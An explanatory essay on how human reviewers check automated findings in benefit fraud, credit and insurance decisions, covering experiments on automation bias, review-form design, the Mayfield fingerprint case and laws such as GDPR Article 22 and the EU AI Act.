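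The cost of a review includes the cost of delaying everything behind it in the queue. Suppose a wrong finding costs £2,000 and a review costs £60 when nothing is waiting. Review is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 3%. If the queue is long enough for the delay to add another £180, the chance has to be above 12%.

When the queue is full, the system has to accept the model's answer. An agency that did the same would let findings take effect unread just when investigators are busiest. Another agency might instead stop issuing findings when the queue is full, but both might describe their policy as a limit on the queue.

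The system learns how reliable the model is only from the answers it sends to the experts. An answer it accepts teaches it nothing, so a few early successes could persuade it to stop asking, much like the investigator who stops checking after 50 correct findings. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by assuming the worst that the evidence reasonably allows. If the experts have confirmed n answers in a row at a given level of confidence, their formula reduces to

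assumed accuracy = e^(−(ln T + ln ln T) / n)

where T is the number of rounds, each bringing at most one question, over which the system will run. With T at 50,000, as in one of their tests, 50 correct answers in a row give an assumed accuracy of only 77%. The investigator in the earlier example would have put it at 98%. With a 3% threshold and no queue, the system would keep asking for reviews until about 430 answers in a row had proved correct.

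The researchers tested the system on mathematics and medical questions. Accounting for the queue made no difference when experts could answer each question before the next arrived, but it made a large difference when questions piled up. The researchers assume that the experts are always right, so a benefit agency that copied the rule would have to allow for errors that investigators miss, because these would make the software look more accurate than it is.

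### Universal Credit reviews and food aid

In 2026 DWP began testing a machine-learning model that picks Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether a claimant is receiving the right amount. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that, according to the department, staff will make every decision and the model only helps choose the cases. The department says these reviews have already prevented £1.7 billion in incorrect payments.

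According to the same article, only 21% of reviews find a payment error. The article attributes this figure to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, but doesn't give the period it covers. The figure appears to describe existing reviews, which would make it the baseline for the new model. If it is right, staff have to review about 476 claims to find 100 with errors. A model that raised the share to 30% would reduce that to about 333, so about 143 fewer people would go through a review that found nothing.

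We can't tell from the 21% how well the department currently picks its cases, because that depends on how many errors a random selection would find. Random reviews would also help test the new model for bias. The lab says that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. If staff have looked harder at one group, they will have found more of its errors, and a model trained on those results could rate that group as more likely to make mistakes.

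The Department for Work and Pensions' *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* announces the first notice requiring banks to flag accounts whose holders may have too much in savings, or may have stayed abroad too long, to qualify for their benefits. The department says a flag doesn't indicate wrongdoing. It also plans to put 2,000 more anti-fraud specialists into jobcentres. At the invented agency's rate of 15 full checks a week each, they could handle 30,000 flags a week, but they will presumably have other work.

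US states, which face federal penalties if they make too many errors in food aid payments, are buying AI systems to catch mistakes in applications before they pay. Marketplace, summarising Rebecca Plevin's reporting for Proof News, says that states are spending millions of dollars on systems that nobody has properly tested. Checking before payment can spare a family a debt later. But if a state holds flagged applications until someone reviews them, a family that filled in the form correctly has to wait for its food money, and every false alarm ahead of it in the queue makes the wait longer.

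## Designing the check itself

Investigators given the same file and the same amount of time may catch different numbers of wrong findings, depending on what they see first and what they have to write down. An agency can change both without hiring anyone. Researchers have tested several designs, mostly on online volunteers judging invented cases and once on working radiologists. None of the experiments below included benefit or fraud investigators.

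### Deciding before seeing the finding

An investigator who makes her first judgement before seeing the software's figure can't stay close to it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on 150 Spanish volunteers in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Each volunteer read witness statements about three defendants and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system also rated each defendant, and its rating fitted the statements in two cases and contradicted them in the third.

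Half the volunteers saw the AI's rating first, clicked to confirm or modify it, and then gave their own judgement. The others gave their judgement before seeing the AI's rating. The screen imitated RisCanvi, which rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. Officials there also confirm or modify the rating without first recording their own view.

| Share of volunteers who were right when the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
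|---|---|---|
| In their own judgement | 66% | 37% |
| When confirming or modifying the AI's rating | 43% | 34% |

Judging first helped a great deal until people saw the AI's rating. Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right on their own, but only 32 were still right after seeing the AI's mistake. The remaining gap between the groups was not statistically significant. Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the wrong rating outright, while 67 chose "medium", halfway between the AI and the witnesses. An investigator might compromise in the same way by halving a debt that she should have cancelled.

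A second experiment with 260 Spanish speakers and nine cases gave similar results. People who judged the cases before seeing the AI's ratings were closer to the evidence when the AI was wrong. But after seeing the ratings, only 31% of them got all three of those cases right, compared with 30% of the others.

Blind judging can also deprive people of good advice. In the first experiment, when the AI was right, 63% of people who saw its ratings before judging got both cases right, compared with 35% of those who judged alone. This difference disappeared in the larger experiment.

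In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers along with the image, and eight recorded a diagnosis before seeing them. When the AI flagged something, the radiologists who saw its answers from the start agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who decided first.

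On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, those who decided first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% vs. 62%) and slightly less often when the AI was right (94% vs. 96%). These differences are uncertain because there were so few participants.

The radiologists who had decided first revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, which was about 5% of the answers where they disagreed with the AI. Some of their confidence was misplaced, because the AI alone was right 94% of the time, while each group of radiologists was right about 90% of the time.

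Expertise may explain why the radiologists held firm and the volunteers didn't, but the default probably mattered too. The radiologists' own answers stood unless they changed them, whereas the volunteers had to confirm or modify the AI's. An agency could likewise let an investigator's recorded judgement stand unless the investigator can name a new fact that changed it. Agudo and colleagues recommend sending disagreements between person and machine to a third party, though they didn't test this.

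A recorded figure also lets the software find large disagreements by itself. In the 2024 experiment *Putting a human in the loop*, people supervising an algorithm adjusted 64% of its recommendations when the error was small and 60% when it was large. If an investigator records an overpayment of £400 and the software calculates £1,200, a simple rule can send the case to a colleague whether or not the investigator thinks the gap is worth mentioning.

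Deciding first didn't measurably slow the radiologists, who spent about 190 seconds per image on average either way. Individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate difference. An investigator already has to work out what the claimant was owed, so writing the answer down might add five minutes.

A hurried investigator can defeat the procedure by typing any figure that unlocks the next screen. The form should at least start empty. The radiologists' form started every likelihood estimate at 0%, and about three-quarters stayed there. Many of those zeros may be real estimates, since most of the findings were absent, but nobody can tell them apart from fields the radiologists left untouched.

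### Revealing the file in stages

The review can't be completely blind, because an investigator's queue normally contains only cases the software has flagged. But the agency can hide the amount, the fraud score and any earlier accusation until she has looked at the evidence.

In *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded*, Itiel Dror and Jeff Kukucka (2021) propose that a forensic examiner start with the evidence itself and record an opinion before learning anything else about the case. The examiner then receives other information in an order based on its relevance, objectivity and potential to bias, and notes any change of opinion. The paper draws on research into how the order of information affects judgement, but it doesn't test whether the full procedure reduces errors.

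In a benefit office, the software could first show the investigator a neutral question, such as "What did this employer pay the claimant in weeks 10 to 22?", instead of a request to confirm an overpayment of £1,200. The investigator would get the weekly wages and calculate the entitlement before seeing the software's amount. She would see the fraud score and the claimant's history last, if she needed them. The claimant still has to know what the match showed, so the agency would write to her at the start, and the investigator would open the reply after recording the calculation.

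Staging takes more time than it seems to. An investigator uses a finding to decide where to look, and without it she may read pages that have nothing to do with the case. The employer and the claimant also reply on different days. If staging makes her reopen each file twice, and she needs five minutes each time to remember the case, she loses ten minutes per case, or two and a half hours a week at 15 cases a week. With 240 files open, she will be tempted to look at everything at once, so the software has to enforce the order.

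### Making people stop before they accept

Some interfaces use cognitive forcing functions, which slow people down without hiding the answer for long. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of these on 199 online volunteers. For each photograph of a meal, the volunteers picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. They had help from a simulated AI that identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

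In the first forced-effort version, people had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. In the second, they had to click a button to see it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while the screen displayed a claim that the AI was processing the image. Two ordinary versions showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

| Share who picked the right ingredient | When the AI was wrong | Over all meals |
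|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| AI with an immediate explanation | 8% | 56% |
| AI with forced effort | 27% | 57% |

Forced effort recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost by seeing a wrong suggestion, and its three versions didn't differ significantly from each other. Overall accuracy was about the same as with the ordinary versions, so people must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that their accuracy in those cases fell from roughly 72% to 67%. An agency would still benefit from forced effort if confirming a wrong finding does more harm than rejecting a correct one, as it often will with accusations of fraud.

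Volunteers found the forced-effort versions more complex, and on average trusted and liked them a little less, though those last two differences weren't statistically significant. The people who most liked and trusted the version they used tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. If a manager picks the interface that staff enjoy most, staff may therefore catch fewer errors.

Waiting 30 seconds for each of 60 findings takes just half an hour a week. But the delay works only if the reviewer spends it thinking about the case, and an investigator with a long queue can use it to work on a different one. She will also soon learn to click a "show suggestion" button as soon as it appears.

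Warnings are even easier to add, but they seem to do little while the AI's answer is on the screen. In the 2026 experiment *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, volunteers judged whether images contained more dark or light cells. On images the AI got wrong, people warned that it could err made mistakes 32% of the time, compared with 35% for people who weren't warned and 4% for people who had no AI.

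### When only rejecting takes effort

Extra work can also make review worse if only one answer requires it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. All of them marked each figure as correct or incorrect, and half also had to type in the right number whenever they marked one as incorrect.

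The abstract by Beck and colleagues reports that requiring workers to type a correction reduced engagement and led them to accept more wrong suggestions. In the results, workers with this requirement did reject fewer figures and miss more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics and the time they took.

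Typing made people more reluctant to reject anything, and whether that matters depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A missed error and a false correction may be equally bad in an emissions database, but in a fraud investigation a missed error leaves someone with a debt they don't owe.

This also explains why Beck's experiment doesn't contradict Buçinca's experiment on meals. Buçinca's volunteers had to make an effort before answering, whatever their answer, while Beck's had to make one only if they disagreed.

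Beck and colleagues suggest that one person judge whether a figure is wrong and another supply the correct one. They didn't test this. Splitting the work would let an investigator reject a finding without recalculating the debt herself. But a colleague would then have to read the file too, so the agency would save time only if rejections were rare or recalculation needed a specialist.

Workers in this experiment caught 82% of misspelt numbers, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. No form would have helped them catch these hardest errors. Likewise, an investigator who doesn't know how the law treats irregular earnings will miss mistakes in that treatment in any interface. Paying a bonus to the most accurate workers made no clear difference either.

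### Naming a source and giving reasons for agreeing

An agency can require investigators to name, in every decision, one source that the system didn't use, with the date and what it showed. It can also ask for a reason whether the investigator agrees or disagrees with the finding, which would avoid the one-sided paperwork of the Home Office's IPIC tool.

Both rules are recommendations, and no experiment seems to have tested either on investigators. The US Department of Labor legally requires unemployment staff to verify a match with a different source, but that requirement isn't evidence that the check works. Beck's experiment, which found that people avoid the answer that takes more typing, comes closest to testing the rule on reasons. But it compared typing for one answer with typing for neither, so we can't tell what happens when both answers require the same amount of typing.

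Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists might have to write down their reasons when they disagree with the AI on a critical finding. If radiologists respond to typing as Beck's workers did, this requirement would make them agree with the AI more often, including when it is wrong.

If a reason and a source take five minutes to write, an investigator doing 15 full checks a week spends an hour and a quarter writing them. One who gives 30 minutes to each of 60 findings spends five hours, a sixth of her week, and will soon be pasting in "consistent with employer records". A better form requires a specific fact, such as "Employer, 4 June: last shift 12 March, final week's pay £310." Inventing such an entry would be fraud, and an auditor can check it with one phone call.

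### Second reviewers and the Mayfield case

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI, whose computer returned 20 candidates. The fourth was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner declared a match, two colleagues confirmed it, and a court-appointed expert later agreed.

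All four were wrong. The Spanish police had reported in April that their own comparison was negative, but the FBI stood by its examiners and arrested Mayfield on 6 May. It released him two weeks later, after the Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud.

The US Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the mistake in 2006 and found that the two men's prints were unusually similar, which would have made the comparison hard for anyone. But the examiners had also reasoned backwards, seeing details in the blurred mark that Mayfield's clear print had suggested to them. Under the staged procedure described above, an examiner would have recorded the details of the mark before looking at any candidate print.

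The colleague who verified the match knew that the first examiner had already declared it, and the court's expert knew the FBI's conclusion. Their opinions therefore added much less than independent examinations would have. The Spanish examiners also knew the FBI's conclusion, but they worked for another police force and could disagree without contradicting a colleague.

For a benefit agency, the value of a second reviewer depends on what she catches among the errors that the first reviewer missed:

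share of wrong findings that pass both = (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂)

Here c₁ is the first reviewer's catch rate and c₂ is the second reviewer's catch rate on the errors that remain. If both are 75%, about 6% of wrong findings get through. If the second reviewer reads the first one's notes and catches only 10% of the remaining errors, over 22% get through, compared with 25% with a single reviewer.

Even a good second review takes time that investigators could spend on other findings. The ten-investigator team can fully check 150 findings a week and catch 22 or 23 of the 30 wrong ones. If two people independently spent two hours each on every case, the team could check only 75 findings and would catch 14 of the 15 wrong ones. It would do better to save second reviews for cases where a mistake would be especially harmful, or where the first reviewer is most likely to have made one.

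Letting the first reviewer choose which cases get a second review is risky. When radiologists saw something that the AI hadn't flagged, those who had decided before seeing its answer wanted a second opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% for the others. For findings that needed urgent care, the figures were 9% and 22%. These averages are rough because some of the radiologists never asked for a second opinion, but people who have already committed to a conclusion may see less need for help. The software should choose the cases and the second reviewer, and hide the first reviewer's conclusion from the second. Otherwise, colleagues will approve each other's decisions as a favour in busy weeks.

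### Explanations that a reviewer can check

Reviewers often want to know why the software reached its conclusion. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops in which 12 people from psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of 82 student answers. Many tried to check every answer, which allowed about 15 seconds each, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They wanted to understand how the AI made its decisions, and they also wanted clearer duties and more contact with other reviewers.

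An explanation can contain everything a reviewer needs to spot an error and still not help. In the experiment on meals, the AI listed the ingredients it had recognised but missed the one with the most carbohydrate. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have noticed the omission, yet only 8% of people picked the right ingredient. With forced effort, 27% of people given the same explanation got it right, so making them think about the meal seems to have helped them use the explanation.

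We can't tell from the experiment whether the explanation increased agreement, because every version that showed the AI's suggestion also explained it. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent and followed its suggestions more, even when they were wrong.

The most useful explanation for an investigator is probably one that states a fact someone outside the agency can confirm or deny. "This employer reported paying the claimant £410 in the week of 3 March" gives the investigator a question to ask. "Score 87: irregular income, recent change of address, long claim" doesn't, because all three details may be true of an honest claimant. She can verify all three, feel that she has been thorough, and still confirm a wrong finding.

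Reading an explanation of an automated finding takes a minute or two. When the queue is long, investigators may read the explanation instead of checking the finding, because it gives them ready-made wording for their reasons. Showing the explanation after the investigator has made a blind first judgement reduces that risk.

### A two-hour check, and a one-hour version

The hypothetical team's full check takes two hours. Here is one way to divide that time, with a shorter version for weeks when only one hour is available. The minutes are illustrative, and nobody has tested these steps together.

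| Step | Full check (minutes) | Half the time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the claim and payment records, with the software's conclusion hidden | 20 | 8 |
| Contact the employer or another source the software didn't use | 25 | 20 |
| Work out what the claimant was owed and record a blind first judgement | 15 | 5 |
| Open the finding and its explanation, and compare the figures | 10 | 2 |
| Hear from the claimant | 30 | 20 |
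| Decide, name the outside source and give a reason for agreeing or disagreeing | 10 | 5 |
| Second review of one case in four, at 40 minutes each | 10 on average | 0 |
| Total | 120 | 60 |

The agency writes to the employer and the claimant on the day the finding arrives, so that they can reply before any deadline. The investigator opens the claimant's reply only after recording her own figure. If the claimant's account changes that figure, she notes which fact changed it.

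A second reviewer checks every proposed accusation of fraud and every case in which the investigator moved from her own figure towards the software's without a new fact, as some of Agudo's volunteers did. The second reviewer sees the evidence and the replies, but not the investigator's or the software's conclusion. She needs only 40 minutes per case because the investigator has already made the calls, but she will repeat any mistake in the call notes unless she rings again. If more than a quarter of cases qualify, the team will get through fewer than 150 a week. Time for seeded cases and random re-examination also has to come out of the same 300 hours.

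When the team has half the time, it should keep both conversations, which take 40 of the 60 minutes, because they can reveal errors that the file doesn't show. The blind figure and the one-line reason are also worth keeping because they take only a few minutes. The team should drop the second review, and without it, an investigator doing the short check shouldn't accuse anyone of fraud. She can decide whether there was an overpayment and leave the question of intent for a full check.

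With one-hour checks, the team can check 300 findings a week instead of 150. If unchecked findings take effect, the short check catches more errors overall as long as it catches more than 37.5% of the wrong findings it covers, half the full check's rate. If unchecked findings lapse, the short check will confirm more correct findings but also more wrong ones, so the team may prefer to do fewer checks in full.

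With only 30 minutes per finding, both conversations no longer fit. The team should then check fewer findings instead of cutting the procedure again.

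## What the law requires of a human reviewer

An investigator with 30 minutes for each finding has no time to call the claimant or the claimant's employer. Whether the investigator's signature legally counts as human review depends on the country, the kind of decision, and often what the agency can prove she did in that time. Lawmakers have written many rules about who must review an automated finding, but hardly any about how long the review should take.

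### When a computer decides alone

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Decisions to stop a benefit or cut off someone's earnings qualify. Fully automated decisions are still allowed if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

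If a reviewer takes a real part in a decision before it is made, Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply. This gives organisations a strong reason to claim that somebody was involved, but the article doesn't define how much involvement is enough. European regulators partly addressed this in guidelines they endorsed in 2018. The involvement must be more than a "token gesture", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

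Four Uber drivers tested this in Amsterdam after Uber deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. They wanted to know how Uber had reached that conclusion. According to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber answered that its software had only raised a suspicion, and that two members of its risk team had then investigated each driver under internal protocols.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this defence, which a lower court had accepted. It found that Uber hadn't shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Turner (2023), a barrister who had assisted the drivers' lawyer. The decisions therefore counted as solely automated.

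WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, reports that nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers. There was also no example or count of cases in which the risk team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the ban permanent.

Uber could describe a procedure with two reviewers and written rules, but had no evidence of what the reviewers did. It would have had a much better answer if it had listed drivers whom the risk team had cleared, with the facts that cleared them. An agency that records its rejected findings and the outside sources its investigators consulted can therefore also use those records in its legal defence.

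The drivers won access to information but did not get their accounts back. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the court found that Uber had wrongly refused requests from three of them, and it rejected the company's argument that trade secrets justified withholding the explanation.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824.99 million for breaking the same article. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator's notice of the fine, the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber deactivated drivers for low ratings or temporarily suspended them for suspected fraud. The fine is therefore not a ruling on human reviewers who rubber-stamp automated decisions.

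Uber is appealing. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Spending two hours on each of those cases would have taken 252 hours, or about eight weeks of one investigator's time, so caseload would be a poor excuse for not reviewing them. There may have been far more temporary fraud suspensions.

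The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to turn the right in Article 22 into a set of conditions for automating decisions, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). If this is adopted, organisations could rely on a computer alone even where a person could have made the decision.

### When the score has already settled the matter

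A lender's clerk can sign every loan refusal without making any of the decisions. The German credit agency SCHUFA sells lenders a score that predicts whether a person will repay. When a rejected loan applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA disclosed only an outline of its method and argued that the lender had made the decision.

On 7 December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the applicant could not have got an explanation from either company. SCHUFA, which calculated the score, would not have owed one because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't have explained a score it had bought.

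The court set no percentage for "strongly", but the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. A claimant's lawyer could make the same argument about a fraud team that agrees with its software 95% of the time. Careful reviewers can also reach that rate when the software is accurate, so even a team that reviews properly needs evidence of its checks.

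The ruling led the Dutch government to doubt whether its tax office's risk profiling was lawful. The Dutch authority responded in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). According to the ministers' summary for parliament in Tweede Kamer (2025), officials don't need a specific law to let software select people for enquiries, provided that any consequences follow only after meaningful human handling and that further conditions are met. The Dutch tax office may therefore let software choose whom to investigate, but if an investigator confirms the software's findings without reading them, the selection no longer meets a condition for being lawful.

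### The AI Act's warning about automation bias

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of AI systems as well as their use. Under Article 14, the developer of a high-risk system must make it possible for people to oversee it effectively. The developer must enable these overseers to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

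Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusual among statutes in naming a psychological effect, automation bias, but making reviewers aware of it is a weak remedy because neither warnings nor training seem to do much to prevent it. An agency could satisfy this part of the article with an on-screen warning that investigators stop noticing after a week.

Article 26 separately requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them "the necessary support". A lawyer could argue that support includes enough time for each case, but neither article mentions time per case or caseload.

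Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The system's logs must identify those people, which is more proof than the Act requires for other kinds of review. But the names don't show how closely either person looked, and a recital allows the system's operator to be one of the two. The article also doesn't require the second person to be unaware of the first one's answer, although knowing it can spoil the second review, as it did in the Mayfield case.

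The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Those services are the most likely to search for a face among thousands, so many of the matches that could lead to an arrest may still need only one reviewer.

The Act's list of high-risk uses covers AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Its entry on credit scoring leaves out AI for detecting financial fraud, so many bank alerts will fall outside Article 14. Simple data matches may fall outside it too, because the Act isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules written entirely by people. Robodebt, which divided annual income by 26, probably wouldn't have counted as AI.

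None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including benefits and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

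### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 with a more permissive one in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't cover earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and a parallel provision uses the same definition for the police.

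The UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains the phrase in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should understand the system's logic and limitations, consider the data behind its output, and have the authority to change the result before it affects the person. She should review every decision, not just a sample, because unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. The organisation should also record how the reviewer took part.

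If the overloaded team fully checks 150 findings a week and lets the other 450 take effect unread, those 450 are solely automated decisions under the draft guidance, whatever the agency calls them. They can still be lawful in Britain, where the agency may automate many significant decisions if it tells people about them, lets them make representations, and provides human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

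Human intervention on request takes far less work than reviewing every finding. If people contested findings at the rate they appealed them in Michigan, about 7%, the team would review about 32 of the 450, which would take 63 hours a week. But 90 of the 450 are wrong, and at the same rate only six of those would reach a reviewer, so the agency would be following the safeguard while leaving most of its mistakes in place.

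One of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement seems generous. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee for lateness, and a manager reviews the system's data and decides to issue a warning. If the clock was wrong, the manager would see the same wrong times. The US Department of Labor wouldn't accept a similar check of an unemployment match, because its staff have to consult a different source. The Dutch authority's July 2025 guidance comes closer to that standard. It requires reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

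In a draft impact assessment, ICO (2026) reported evidence that British organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO's final guidance was still pending in August 2026, and a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, isn't expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice*.

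### Insurance denials in the United States

American lawmakers have concentrated on health insurers. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), which took effect after 30 June 2026, requires a medical director to "individually review" every denial of a claim or a request for prior authorisation that an insurer bases on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source.

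The enacted law doesn't mention artificial intelligence. An earlier Arizona House version would have banned insurers from using AI to deny claims on medical grounds. The enacted law's broader wording may protect patients better, because an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its software is only a list of codes. The law also bars the director from relying entirely on a nurse's recommendation.

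The law requires no record of the review, so a patient may struggle to prove that a director didn't read her file, though the director's claim totals could help. The Cigna doctor who denied about 60,000 claims in one month would have needed 1,000 hours to spend one minute on each, and a 31-day month has only 744. A court wouldn't need a statutory minimum review time to see that somebody working at that rate wasn't reviewing claims individually. At 600 claims a month, this would be much harder to tell. An insurer might also avoid the duty to review by denying a claim for a missing code instead of for lack of medical necessity.

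California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, names AI along with algorithms and other software. These tools may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law is more specific than Arizona's because it lists what the reviewer must consider. A doctor who signed a batch without opening any records would find it hard to claim compliance. State regulators must also be able to inspect the tool, and they don't have to wait for a patient to sue.

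Federal rules for Medicare Advantage plans are similar. If a plan expects to refuse care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other professional with suitable expertise must review the case first. The plan must base its decision on the patient's own history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. In February 2024 the agency that runs Medicare told plans that software may predict how long a patient will need care, but they can't end nursing-home or other post-acute care based on that prediction alone. UnitedHealth says its doctors already work this way. The rule doesn't directly address a target for the staff who decide which cases reach those doctors.

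People whom Medicare itself suspects of fraud may have less protection. Edo Banach, a lawyer who works on appeals by hospices, told Hospice News that contractors' replies contained language no human would write, and that officials sometimes changed their position once a person got involved. He wants human oversight before anyone accuses a hospice of fraud or rejects its rebuttal. He speaks for one side of these disputes, and Medicare's administrators didn't answer the outlet's questions about how they use AI.

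### A limit of 100 slides a day

Neither these laws nor the ICO's draft test sets a maximum caseload or a minimum time for a review. But when the Dutch authority consulted on its guidance in March 2025, it warned that time constraints on an employee can affect the outcome of a decision, according to Privacy-Web's *Consultatie betekenisvolle menselijke tussenkomst bij algoritmische besluitvorming*.

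Where the law does address time, it usually sets a deadline. Medicare Advantage plans have seven days to decide an ordinary request for care and 72 hours for an urgent one. These limits protect patients from long waits, but a plan that employs too few doctors can meet them only by shortening the reviews.

The law can limit a reviewer's workload. US laboratory regulations, made under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, limit technicians who look for cancer cells in cervical smears and other samples to 100 slides in 24 hours. Technicians must spread those 100 slides over at least eight hours, an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. The regulations also forbid laboratories to use the maximum as a performance target.

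Many technicians have a lower limit. A supervisor must set each person's limit according to performance and reassess it at least every six months. To judge performance, the laboratory re-examines some of the technician's work, including at least 10% of the cervical cases she called negative. Her limit therefore depends partly on how many abnormal slides she misses. An investigator's limit could similarly depend on the results of random re-examination and seeded cases.

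The US Food and Drug Administration specifies how to count slides toward a technician's daily limit when a computer selects the areas to examine. A slide counts as half a slide if the technician looks only at those areas, and as one and a half if she then examines the whole slide. A technician who doubts the computer therefore uses up more of her limit, but nobody expects her to do the extra work in the same time.

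Investigations vary more than slides do, and investigators often have to wait for replies. A legal limit on open cases would be a poor equivalent of a limit on slides, because slow replies can double a caseload without shortening any check. A limit on the number of findings each investigator may confirm in a week would work better. If the limit were 15, the invented team could confirm only 150 findings a week. Since the team couldn't exceed that by working faster, the agency would have to hire more people, issue fewer findings or let the rest lapse.

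### Can a review duty make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology policy, argues that laws of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to correct algorithms as policymakers expect. He also found that because the policies seem to offer protection, governments can use them to justify flawed or controversial systems without fixing them, and vendors and agencies can shift responsibility onto the reviewer.

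His first objection is partly about human limits and partly about working conditions. Patent examiners did better with more time, so some failures of review come from understaffing. But the pathologists sometimes went along with the AI's mistakes even without a countdown, so more time would leave much of the problem of human limits unsolved.

The second objection is harder to test because we don't know which systems governments would have abandoned if they couldn't have promised human review. Regulators share some of the concern. The EDPS (2025), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, cautions against simply adding a human to the decision-making process. Spatola warns of "procedural theater" and cites Ruschemeier and Hondrich, who argue that the legal distinction between automated and human decisions is too simple because automation bias can distort a decision that a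 human nominally controls.

Defenders of a review duty can reply that it gives courts something to test. The Amsterdam judges could ask Uber what its risk team had done only because the law distinguished a human decision from an automated one. Uber had to show that its review was real, which mattered a great deal because only Uber had the records. Patients suing UnitedHealth have had some success with a similar argument, based on the promises in their contracts about who would decide.

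This reply is convincing about organisations that someone takes to court, but most people who receive a wrong finding never bring a case. Gilman makes a related point about the US constitutional right to a hearing before the government cuts a benefit. Hearings deal with one person at a time, so a claimant can win hers while the same fault produces debts for many other people. Hearings also achieve little if nobody can explain how the algorithm works, and any remedy may come years after the harm.

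Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then examine and reject the plan. For a fraud system, the evidence could be the share of seeded cases that reviewers catch, which none of the laws above requires anyone to measure.

A pilot may not show how well reviewers will perform later. Investigators who catch most wrong findings in a pilot may catch far fewer when the full system sends them four times as many cases. An agency would need to test its reviewers at the workload it plans to give them, and again after a year on the job.
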